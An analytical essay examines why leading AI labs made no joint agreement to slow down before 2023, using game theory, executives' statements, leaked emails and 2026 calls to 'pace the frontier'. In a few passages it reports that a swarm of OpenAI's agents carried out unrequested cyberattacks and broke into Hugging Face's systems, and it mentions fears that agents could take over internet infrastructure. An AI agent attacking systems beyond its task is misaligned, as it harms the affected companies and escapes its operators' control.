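The January 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar principle on race avoidance also held a panel on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's programme lists nine panel members, including Hassabis, Musk and Bostrom. Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight of General AI development* gives rough quotations from the discussion.

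Hassabis said that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps on spending time to verify their systems, even if that took three years. When asked to name a core challenge, he chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it doesn't make their systems more capable and may hold them back. He expected such a race to be especially hard to avoid where governments were involved.

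This comes close to describing an assurance problem. The restraint would be joint and require sacrifice, and Hassabis thought it would be harder to coordinate developers than to persuade them to care. However, he didn't say that DeepMind would stop for three years if the others agreed to, or suggest what would trigger the pause. He had in mind verifying AI systems, and didn't explain how the developers would check on one another.

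Bostrom told the same panel that whoever was ahead should have a large enough lead to slow down for a few months near the end. Given the advantages of being first, he found it hard to see how progress could go slowly unless only one developer was in a position to stop and think. A developer with that large a lead would not need assurance that others would slow down too. But a lab that accepts this argument and trusts itself has a reason to race for the lead, and its rivals may reason the same way.

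Guerreschi also prints an unattributed remark in favour of a government regulator like those for cars and aircraft. It was probably Musk's, since the speaker mentioned dealing with such agencies all the time. Like Altman's posts, the remark was a request for a law, not an offer to other labs.

### The "gray zone"

Hassabis's best-known remark on the subject comes from an episode of DeepMind's podcast dated 15 March 2022. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," Hassabis replied. He said he had always imagined that as AI approached a "gray zone" before AGI, it might be best to stop pushing performance. Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. He pictured the world's leading scientists gathering to do this, like the superheroes in the Avengers films. He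 had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than the famous problems in mathematics.

Earlier in the interview, he had described this zone. He expected AI to improve gradually and then cross a threshold, with systems beginning to seem "interesting and strange" shortly before. The signs he would look for were a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, and a system that came up with its own problem to solve. He said he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI arrived within a decade or two.

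No other early statement describes in such detail when to pause. But Hassabis didn't mention rivals. Fry had asked about DeepMind, so Hassabis may have meant that DeepMind would pause alone, though he also said he would be "advocating" a pause, which suggests a policy for the whole field. If DeepMind paused alone, it would be stopping when a rival could gain most by carrying on, and a stag-hunt player who isn't sure the others will cooperate would not do that. A pause across the field would need an agreement, which he didn't describe. He also didn't say whether Google, which owned DeepMind, would let him stop.

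The signs are also hard to use as a trigger, because experts could easily disagree about whether an idea is original, and outsiders would not know what DeepMind's unreleased systems had produced. The promise in OpenAI's Charter likewise left the hard decisions until somebody was close to AGI.

A month earlier, in the same series, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said he had long thought there was a roughly even chance of AGI by about 2030. He did not propose any restraint in the passage about timing.

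| Statement | Who would hold back? | Trigger | Conditional on rivals? | Could anyone tell? | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2014 | Not stated | None | No | No | Concern |
| Altman, early 2015 | Every developer, by law | An undefined "checkpoint" | No | Regulators could, in part | Concern, and a call for regulation |
| Hassabis, January 2017 | The most capable developers, together | None | Implied, since they would have to agree | No | Most of an assurance problem |
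| Legg, February 2022 | Not stated | None | No | No | A forecast |
| Hassabis, March 2022 | DeepMind or the whole field | The "gray zone" | Not stated | No | Possible willingness to pause |

Amodei had a different strategy for influencing other labs, a "race to the top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He described it in November 2026, looking back on what he believed when he helped found Anthropic in 2021. He wrote that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he said, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

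The first lab in such a race doesn't need assurance, because it gains from the practice even if nobody follows. In the two-by-two game, competition for staff raises S, the payoff for being careful alone, and lowers T, the payoff for being careless alone. This may work well for publishing safety research, which attracts the people a lab wants to hire. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a lab that slows down could lose the lead that makes it attractive to them. Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

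### Refusals in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Their explanations came after the period in question, but they help to show how seriously to take the earlier statements.

Hassabis gave several reasons for refusing. He said a pause by the signatories alone would be useless because the whole world, including China, had to stop, and he asked who would have monitored it. These are the objections of a player who lacks assurance that others will cooperate. But he also argued that a long moratorium could make matters worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so by the end of a ten-year halt a talented programmer might be able to build advanced AI at home. He preferred a race among a few leading developers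 who all knew one another.

That last argument would apply even if Hassabis trusted every other lab completely. It implies that a joint pause on AI with no limit on hardware might be worse than joint racing. If he believed this, the labs' choice about such a pause was closer to deadlock than to a stag hunt, and better assurance that the others would pause would not have changed his mind.

Amodei also questioned the value of a pause. In September 2026, he wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By this account, he objected because it was too early to pause, not because he was waiting for other labs to commit.

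In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. It would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But they also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. This proposal was closer to an assurance arrangement than anything in Altman's 2015 posts because it combined a joint limit with an outside enforcer.

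The heads of most of the major labs signed a one-sentence statement that same month. It called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not commit the signatories to any restraint. Hassabis said he signed to counter people who denied any risk.

### "You could just slow down"

By February 2025, Hassabis was saying that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them and that this agreement was getting harder to reach, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He made his most direct statement about a joint pause at Davos the following January, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January. His answer has the form of a conditional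 commitment, although the interviewer supplied the condition and he only had to agree.

Hassabis and Amodei also spoke together at Davos, and the World Economic Forum published a machine-generated transcript. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, to give society time to adapt, but said it "would require some coordination". He also wanted international minimum standards for deploying AI. Amodei expected AI to outdo people at everything within perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the longer timeline and asked why the field couldn't slow down to match it.

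The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He wanted the United States to stop selling them advanced chips. He said that would leave a competition "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

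Amodei was in effect describing two games. He thought the labs could already trust one another enough to slow down, but that China could not be trusted to join them, so he proposed weakening China's developers until they no longer affected the result. Weakening them would make an agreement easier, but his confidence about Hassabis was untested. He was on stage with one friendly rival, and at least three other companies were near the front. The two men also didn't say how they would reach an agreement or check on each other.

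### The calls to pace the frontier

Leaders' requests for a slowdown became more specific during 2026. In June, the Anthropic Institute called for a slowdown at the end of an essay about AI that can design its own successor, and Felstead reports that Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with verification. Anthropic also indicated that it would not pause alone. Together, these two positions are those of a player in a stag hunt. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published the same month, Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and asked for regulation that could keep up with the technology.

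In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support tools for slowing the whole field. Fudenberg and Koh describe the signatories as computer scientists, but they also include executives. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Sutskever wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also said he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

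Schulman's reason fits a stag hunt well, because a public list lets people at rival companies who support a slowdown see one another's names and know that the others have seen theirs. But the list shows only what the signatories think, and most of them can't decide how fast their companies move.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on Saturday 12 September. He said he had changed his mind since 2023 because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He also thought that researchers could now make use of extra time, because current models were powerful enough to study, and that even a year or two more could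 greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei defined pacing as ensuring that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than as a halt to training. His three steps answer the four questions better than any of the early statements do. In the first step, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators immediately and on its own. Companies in democratic countries would take the second step together, and the third would bring in authoritarian governments. Amodei also limited the slowdown, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more time than their lead over China. How much slowing he would support therefore depended on the progress of a rival outside the agreement, and other people might dispute his estimate of that progress.

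Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders responded the same day. Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the lab formerly called xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Early in the afternoon, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Hassabis said that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through". Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but he had signed the 2023 letter.

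None of the three replies included terms on which the writer's own lab would slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, noticed this and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect the companies already in the lead.

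Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He argued that it is easy to endorse pacing and much harder to defend any particular mechanism, since all of them have flaws. Without a shared definition, labs can't assure one another that they will pace. If one lab understood pacing as longer safety tests and another as a limit on computing power, each could accuse the other of cheating while keeping to the agreement as it understood it.

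At the end of November Amodei ruled out a halt more firmly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and a universal pause would address that concern. His other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply if every country stopped. He seems to want a joint slowdown but not a joint halt. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it does depend on a change in the company's own beliefs, which nobody outside could observe.

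### Sincere offers or cheap reputation

The leaders who made the early statements may have been sincerely willing to hold back but seen no sign that others would. The best evidence for this is Hassabis's consistency. He called coordination a central problem in 2017, imagined a pause in 2022, asked about monitoring when he refused to sign the 2023 letter, and in 2026 accepted the idea of a joint pause. He made the first two remarks before voters or legislators were paying much attention to AI, so he had less to gain from them politically than he would have later. Altman asked for regulation before he had a lab that regulators could favour.

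The more cynical view is that leaders made such remarks to look responsible. A lab that warns about AI can attract cautious researchers and reassure officials without delaying any products. None of the early statements required the speaker to give anything up, and each left it to the speaker or to some future authority to decide when restraint should begin. Hassabis's signs of the "gray zone" show how much discretion this leaves. At Davos in 2026 he said that AI could not yet come up with the important question or hypothesis, and that one or two ingredients might still be missing. He had listed nearly the same abilities in 2022, so by his own test the time to pause had arguably not come. He may well have been right about the technology, but a leader who decides for himself whether the test has been met can keep postponing the pause.

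Lab leaders' conduct in 2023 is consistent with either sincere or insincere support for slowing down together. The proposed pause bound only its signatories and had no monitor. A sincere leader would refuse it for those reasons, and an insincere one would use them as an excuse. Musk's conduct is also ambiguous. He signed the letter and launched xAI the same year, when a pause by the leading labs would have helped a newcomer catch up. But someone who wanted everyone to stop, and saw that they wouldn't, might also have started a lab.

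Lab leaders also had commercial and political motives for their 2026 statements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Berkowitz notes that Congress was under pressure to act 51 days before the midterm elections, and that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But the desire to protect a lead can't explain why Altman and Musk agreed, unless they expected the slowdown to help them catch up or thought agreeing would do them no harm.

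A rival should learn little from a leader's words alone. Suppose a leader who would hold back is 90% likely to say so in public, and one who wouldn't is 70% likely to say the same, because it pleases staff and officials. A rival that starts at even odds should then put the chance that the leader is sincere at 56%, below the two-thirds threshold in the running example. Suppose the leader also takes a step that 60% of sincere leaders would take but only 20% of insincere ones. The rival's estimate then rises to 79%, and cooperating becomes the better choice.

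Before 2023, labs took few such steps to match their leaders' words. They took more in 2026, when Anthropic let evaluators in and delayed a training run. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This meant giving up or postponing a great deal of money, but a company can have other reasons to stay private, and doing so need not slow its AI development. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) contrasts Altman with Amodei, who was very worried but not enough to delay Anthropic's own sale of shares.

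The evidence probably supports some of each account. Hassabis had clearly thought about joint restraint for years and seems to have wanted it in some form. By his own account, Amodei didn't want a pause in 2023, so at least one leader would have needed more than assurance that the others would slow down too. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that it can outweigh his company's interests. Amodei had compared Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, however sincere its chief executive may be.

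## Why no restraint agreement formed before 2023

A restraint agreement is a commitment by two or more labs to one another to take a precaution or slow down on stated terms, with some way of checking compliance. By the end of 2022, labs had produced shared principles and joint advice but no known restraint agreement, so even a lab leader who sincerely wanted joint restraint would have had no known agreement to sign.

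### What labs had signed by the end of 2022

The Partnership on AI came closest to a standing forum for the leading companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it as a non-profit in September 2016, and someone from DeepMind represented Google on its ten-seat board. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that it would do research and recommend best practices but did not intend to lobby governments, and thought one of its aims was to calm public fears about AI. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, described it as "a forum for open discussion".

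Members of the Partnership on AI said they would "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in its *Tenets*. One is to make sure that AI is robust and "operates within secure constraints". The last is to create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers, which is roughly what players in a stag hunt need. But the tenets don't specify which tests a company must run or what event would require it to delay a system, and they give members no way to check whether a company has kept its word.

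The Partnership's growth also made a pact between labs less likely. Six non-profit organisations joined the board in 2017, and membership later passed 50, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Few of those members could have slowed AI down. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, writing that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now was applying a high standard, since it wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition.

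| Arrangement | Who promised what to whom | Terms | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Members endorsed shared aims | General principles | None |
| Asilomar principle on race avoidance (2017) | Individuals endorsed a norm for all developers | Avoid "corner-cutting", with no detail | None |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | OpenAI made a public promise alone | Stop competing if a suitable rival nears AGI | None |
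| Joint recommendations (2022) | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs advised the industry | Good practice in deploying language models | None |

OpenAI's Charter had a trigger but no second party. The 2022 recommendations had three parties, but they made no promises to one another.

### If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma

Altman asked for a law in early 2015, but his request doesn't show whether he was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would have raced even if it were sure that the others would hold back. Promises would have been useless, so a lab that wanted restraint should have asked for a law. But a player in a stag hunt who expects the others to defect might also ask for one.

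Altman's private reasoning is just as ambiguous. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' emails made public through his legal dispute with Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. Racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so the email fits either game.

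Greg Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk fits a stag hunt better. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". However, he was listing ways for OpenAI to keep the "moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool, so he saw an advantage in saying this even if he meant it.

Some labs may not have wanted joint restraint. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, strongly rejected the view that AI is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. A lab that prefers that all labs race rather than all slow down is in a deadlock, and would turn down even an enforceable agreement.

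The best evidence of a prisoner's dilemma would be a lab refusing a restraint agreement that it knew the others would keep. Nobody is known to have offered such an agreement before 2023, so the absence of one is compatible with any of these games except the harmony game.

### If AGI seemed too far away

If lab leaders had expected AGI to take many decades, they would have seen little point in agreeing when to stop. Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, sounded cautious about how close AGI was in a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, writing, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas."

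But other emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives* suggest that the founders thought AGI might be close. Musk wrote that same month that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that computers could be powerful enough in as little as four years and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four, which would put AGI between 2023 and 2025. In January 2018 Brockman said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. These claims were partly sales pitches, since the founders were asking Musk for money and computers, but people who even partly believed them had reason to think about how the race would end.

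OpenAI planned for the last stage of the race while AGI still seemed distant. Its Charter, published in April 2018, commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. That distance should have made an agreement between labs easier, because no lab could be sure that it would be the one giving up a lead. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI firms to commit in advance to sharing extreme profits, relied on the same reasoning.

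The danger seemed distant, which helps explain the lack of urgency. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and another company, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Labs had no comparable shock before 2023, whereas chemical companies and nuclear utilities had a disaster to respond to when they organised themselves, and did so only after it.

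### If nobody could define or check restraint

By 2022, no labs seem to have opened talks and got stuck, or agreed on a few narrow steps they could check. This suggests that the difficulty was not in drafting an agreement or inspecting compliance.

Drafting an agreement was probably the easier problem. Only nine months after the period ended, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that labs pause together after a failed test and resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. Tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage in 2022, but a lab could have proposed the outline of such a scheme earlier.

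Checking compliance was harder, because no outsider could have certified in 2022 that a lab had no secret training run. Labs had still not solved this problem four years later. The Decoder reported that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said the tools to coordinate a slowdown didn't yet exist. A slowdown agreement in 2022 would therefore have faced serious problems. But the biologists of 1974 paused their experiments without inspectors, so labs could have started talking, or tried a short pause on one kind of work, before they had fully solved verification.

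### If too many labs could enter

A restraint agreement loses its value if newcomers can ignore it. If this explains why none formed, the leading labs should have worried mainly about outsiders, and an agreement should have been easiest to reach when the field was smallest.

OpenAI's founders saw very few serious rivals. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips labs use to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Six months later, Musk warned that without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". If these estimates were roughly right, an agreement between Google, Facebook and OpenAI would have covered most of the computing power that the founders thought mattered. Cooperation among three parties is difficult, but much easier than among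 ten.

OpenAI's history is the best argument on the other side. A pact between Google's two laboratories in early 2015 wouldn't have bound OpenAI, and by the end of that year Musk wanted to announce a billion dollars in funding for this new competitor. Anthropic followed in 2021 and xAI in 2023. New labs might well have broken up an agreement after a few years, but that doesn't explain why the existing labs never tried to make one.

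### Founders who feared each other's success

Distrust is the best-documented explanation. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

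In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to find a way to slow down a rival, Hassabis. Otherwise, she wrote, there was "a very low probability of a good future", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully. Neither of them suggested in the exchange that OpenAI might slow down in return.

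The founders didn't fully trust one another either. Musk wanted to run a new for-profit OpenAI, and Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In the same email, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them. People who shared an office and a mission couldn't agree on who should control AGI, so they were unlikely to reach an agreement on it with a competitor.

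Lab leaders mostly feared what a rival would do after winning the race to AGI, and worried less about whether it would keep a promise. Inspectors can help check whether a lab is keeping its promises, but they can't predict what its chief executive would do with AGI.

This fear can also change the game. In the running example, with payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, suppose each lab has an even chance of reaching AGI first when they behave alike, but a lone careless lab gets there first nine times in ten. If each lab also loses 2 when its rival wins, the payoffs fall to 9, −0.8, 7.8 and 4, and the trust threshold rises from two thirds to 80%. If that loss is more than 5, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because a careful race still leaves the rival an even chance of winning. A complete pause would avoid this for as long as it lasted, since nobody wins during a pause.

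The fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis also casts doubt on the Charter's promise to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival. Two of OpenAI's founders had written about such a dictatorship less than seven months before OpenAI published the Charter. DeepMind, which Hassabis led, was the rival most likely to get close to AGI first, and the two founders might not have thought it qualified for OpenAI's help.

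Brockman saw even the Partnership on AI as a competitive move, writing in January 2018 that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He still suggested its head for OpenAI's board because she would bring "outside credibility".

The emails are limited evidence because they come from one side, reached the public through a lawsuit, and don't show what Hassabis thought of OpenAI. Distrust also didn't rule out all cooperation, since Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel at Asilomar in 2017.

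### If nobody had the standing to call a meeting

The groups that brought labs together before 2023, such as the Future of Life Institute and GoodAI, had no power over them. The Partnership on AI had the companies as members but no mandate to limit what they built. If labs had failed to agree because they lacked a powerful convener, they should have signed agreements soon after one appeared.

In November 2015, Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to make the conversation about humanity winning rather than any one company. Within three weeks, Altman told Musk that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits to try to kill the new lab. OpenAI could hardly act as a neutral party while it was competing with DeepMind for the same researchers.

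Formal authority isn't always necessary, however. Berg and his colleagues had none over most of the biologists they asked to pause in 1974. A similar letter from a few leading people in AI, naming an experiment they would put off themselves, might have persuaded labs to pause too, but no one published one.

### A subject that people avoided

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, offers a reason why no restraint agreement had formed. In Grace's experience, people who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent years trying to make it safe, but had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless and stopped considering the idea. She thought this was a double standard, since both projects looked extremely difficult.

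Grace collected the reasons people gave her against trying to slow AI down. Some thought that a slowdown would hold back only the most careful developers, or only the United States. Others thought it was impossible to coordinate the whole world, or that safety research would be most useful just before dangerous AI arrived. Many people in AI safety also had friends at the labs, and feared that calling for a slowdown would look like a betrayal and reduce their influence there. Grace replied that many AI researchers shared their worries, so asking for caution was a way of cooperating with those researchers.

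She also suspected less respectable motives, such as that people who loved technology disliked sounding like Luddites and that some hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could mean something as ordinary as lobbying labs to agree on when to pause a release. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

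Grace answered that restraint is common. Societies have held back nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research out of caution, which was sometimes excessive. She also argued that people often coordinate without an agreement, for example when everyone avoids something because it is bad for them or because others would condemn it.

Her evidence is personal, as she acknowledged when she called her view of a large community a "one-person window". She also acknowledged that people had thought seriously about slowing down at some later stage, such as deployment. Work by Dafoe, Askell and others confirms this, but most of it is about taking more care, and little of it is about going slower. Altman's email of May 2015 supports her more directly. In it he raised the possibility of stopping AI, rejected it in a sentence, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He had asked for regulation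 only a few months before, and in June he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the new lab had got going.

In *Racing through a minefield*, published on the same day as Grace's essay, Karnofsky (2022) compared developers of powerful AI to people racing through a minefield in which one mine could kill them all. A developer that moves too fast may set off a catastrophe, and one that moves too slowly may leave the field to someone less careful. He imagined two companies that would each "love to move slowly and be careful" but fear that the other will get there first. This is a stag hunt, although he didn't call it one. He suggested that the companies might strike a deal, from sharing safety research to merging, as long as it didn't break competition law.

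Karnofsky didn't suggest terms for the deal, name the companies or say who should approach whom. Avoiding races was one of six activities he recommended, and he advised labs to start practising for it. He also thought careful developers shouldn't simply stop, because the careless ones would then have the most powerful systems. Karnofsky was one of the field's most influential funders, and in late December 2022 he was still describing an agreement between labs as something to prepare for.

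The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out three months after people began to discuss restraint, as we would expect if silence had been the main obstacle. But the leading labs didn't pause, so people's reluctance to raise the subject can't have been the only obstacle.

### What companies signed from 2023 onwards

Governments soon became the convener the labs had lacked. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test models before release, including with outside experts, protect unreleased models from theft and share information about risks. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety research and best practices. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to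 publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

| Arrangement | Did labs commit to one another? | Terms | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | No, each made a public promise | Testing, security and sharing of information | No independent one |
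| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Only to work together | Joint research and best practices | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No, each made a public promise | Stop if risks exceed limits that the company sets for itself | Mostly the company's own reports |
| White House accord (2026) | They signed together, but voluntarily | Safety controls and audits, with no limit on speed | Outside auditors, due by the end of 2026 |

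These events considerably strengthen the idea that labs lacked a convener. Companies that had produced almost nothing jointly in seven years signed within months of a request from governments that could regulate them. They may have signed to head off regulation, but the power to regulate is part of what enables a government to act as convener.

The Seoul commitments weaken several other explanations. They include a condition for stopping that many companies accepted, although each company chose its own limits. The signatories came from several continents and included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, so a crowded field doesn't prevent joint statements. Musk's xAI and OpenAI both signed three months after Musk sued OpenAI, so personal hostility doesn't prevent them either.

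But none of these promises depended on what another lab did, and most covered precautions that companies had other reasons to take. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma could have signed all of them, so they are poor evidence about whether the same companies would slow down together.

### Whether labs have agreed to slow down by December 2026

No reciprocal agreement between labs to slow down was publicly known in early December 2026. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there were no formal agreements to pause or slow down in August. The lab leaders' calls for pacing in September changed the tone but produced no such pact. Only the subscribers whose antitrust suit Huamani reported say that one exists.

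The White House accord is the closest thing to a restraint agreement so far. Its six signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the standards are specific and the auditors can report a failure to the other signatories, the accord could become a restraint agreement about precautions, though it still wouldn't limit how fast each company develops AI.

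Anthropic's delay of its next training run is real restraint, but it doesn't depend on a rival doing the same. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among Amodei's proposals for legislation, separately from the steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

Labs still disagree about who should set the pace. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By mid-September, the leading labs had privately discussed creating a new safety body (International Business Times, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would be setting limits for everyone (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Cohere had joined an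 earlier effort by co-writing the 2022 recommendations, but it doubted that the leading labs had the right to lead this one.

### Causes and obstacles that nobody reached

For a restraint agreement to work, somebody has to want it and propose it, and the parties have to settle the terms, accept them and keep to them. It seems that nobody got as far as proposing one before 2023. Cheating, inspection, newcomers and competition law would have caused problems at later stages, so they can explain the lack of an agreement only if people expected those problems and therefore didn't try.

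In 2015, Altman thought AI development couldn't be stopped, so he didn't propose stopping it. His email doesn't explain why he thought so, which means it isn't evidence for any particular obstacle. There is better evidence for distrust, which the founders wrote about at the time and acted on by hiring faster and seeking more money and computers. Distrust, the lack of a convener, and the habit of not discussing a slowdown were probably the main reasons nobody offered a deal. A belief that AGI was distant may have made all three easier to tolerate. It remains unknown whether the labs' payoffs would have ruled out a deal anyway.

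If inspectors in 2018 could have detected any secret training run, OpenAI's founders would still have feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, and would probably not have approached him. If the founders and Hassabis had instead trusted one another's intentions but had no inspectors, they might at least have met, as the biologists did, and started to work out what they could promise.

By 2026 lab leaders were openly discussing a slowdown and the White House had brought them together, so they had begun to face the later obstacles to an agreement. The companies had to find a way to check one another's training, defend themselves against an antitrust suit and decide what to do about Chinese developers who had made no similar promise.
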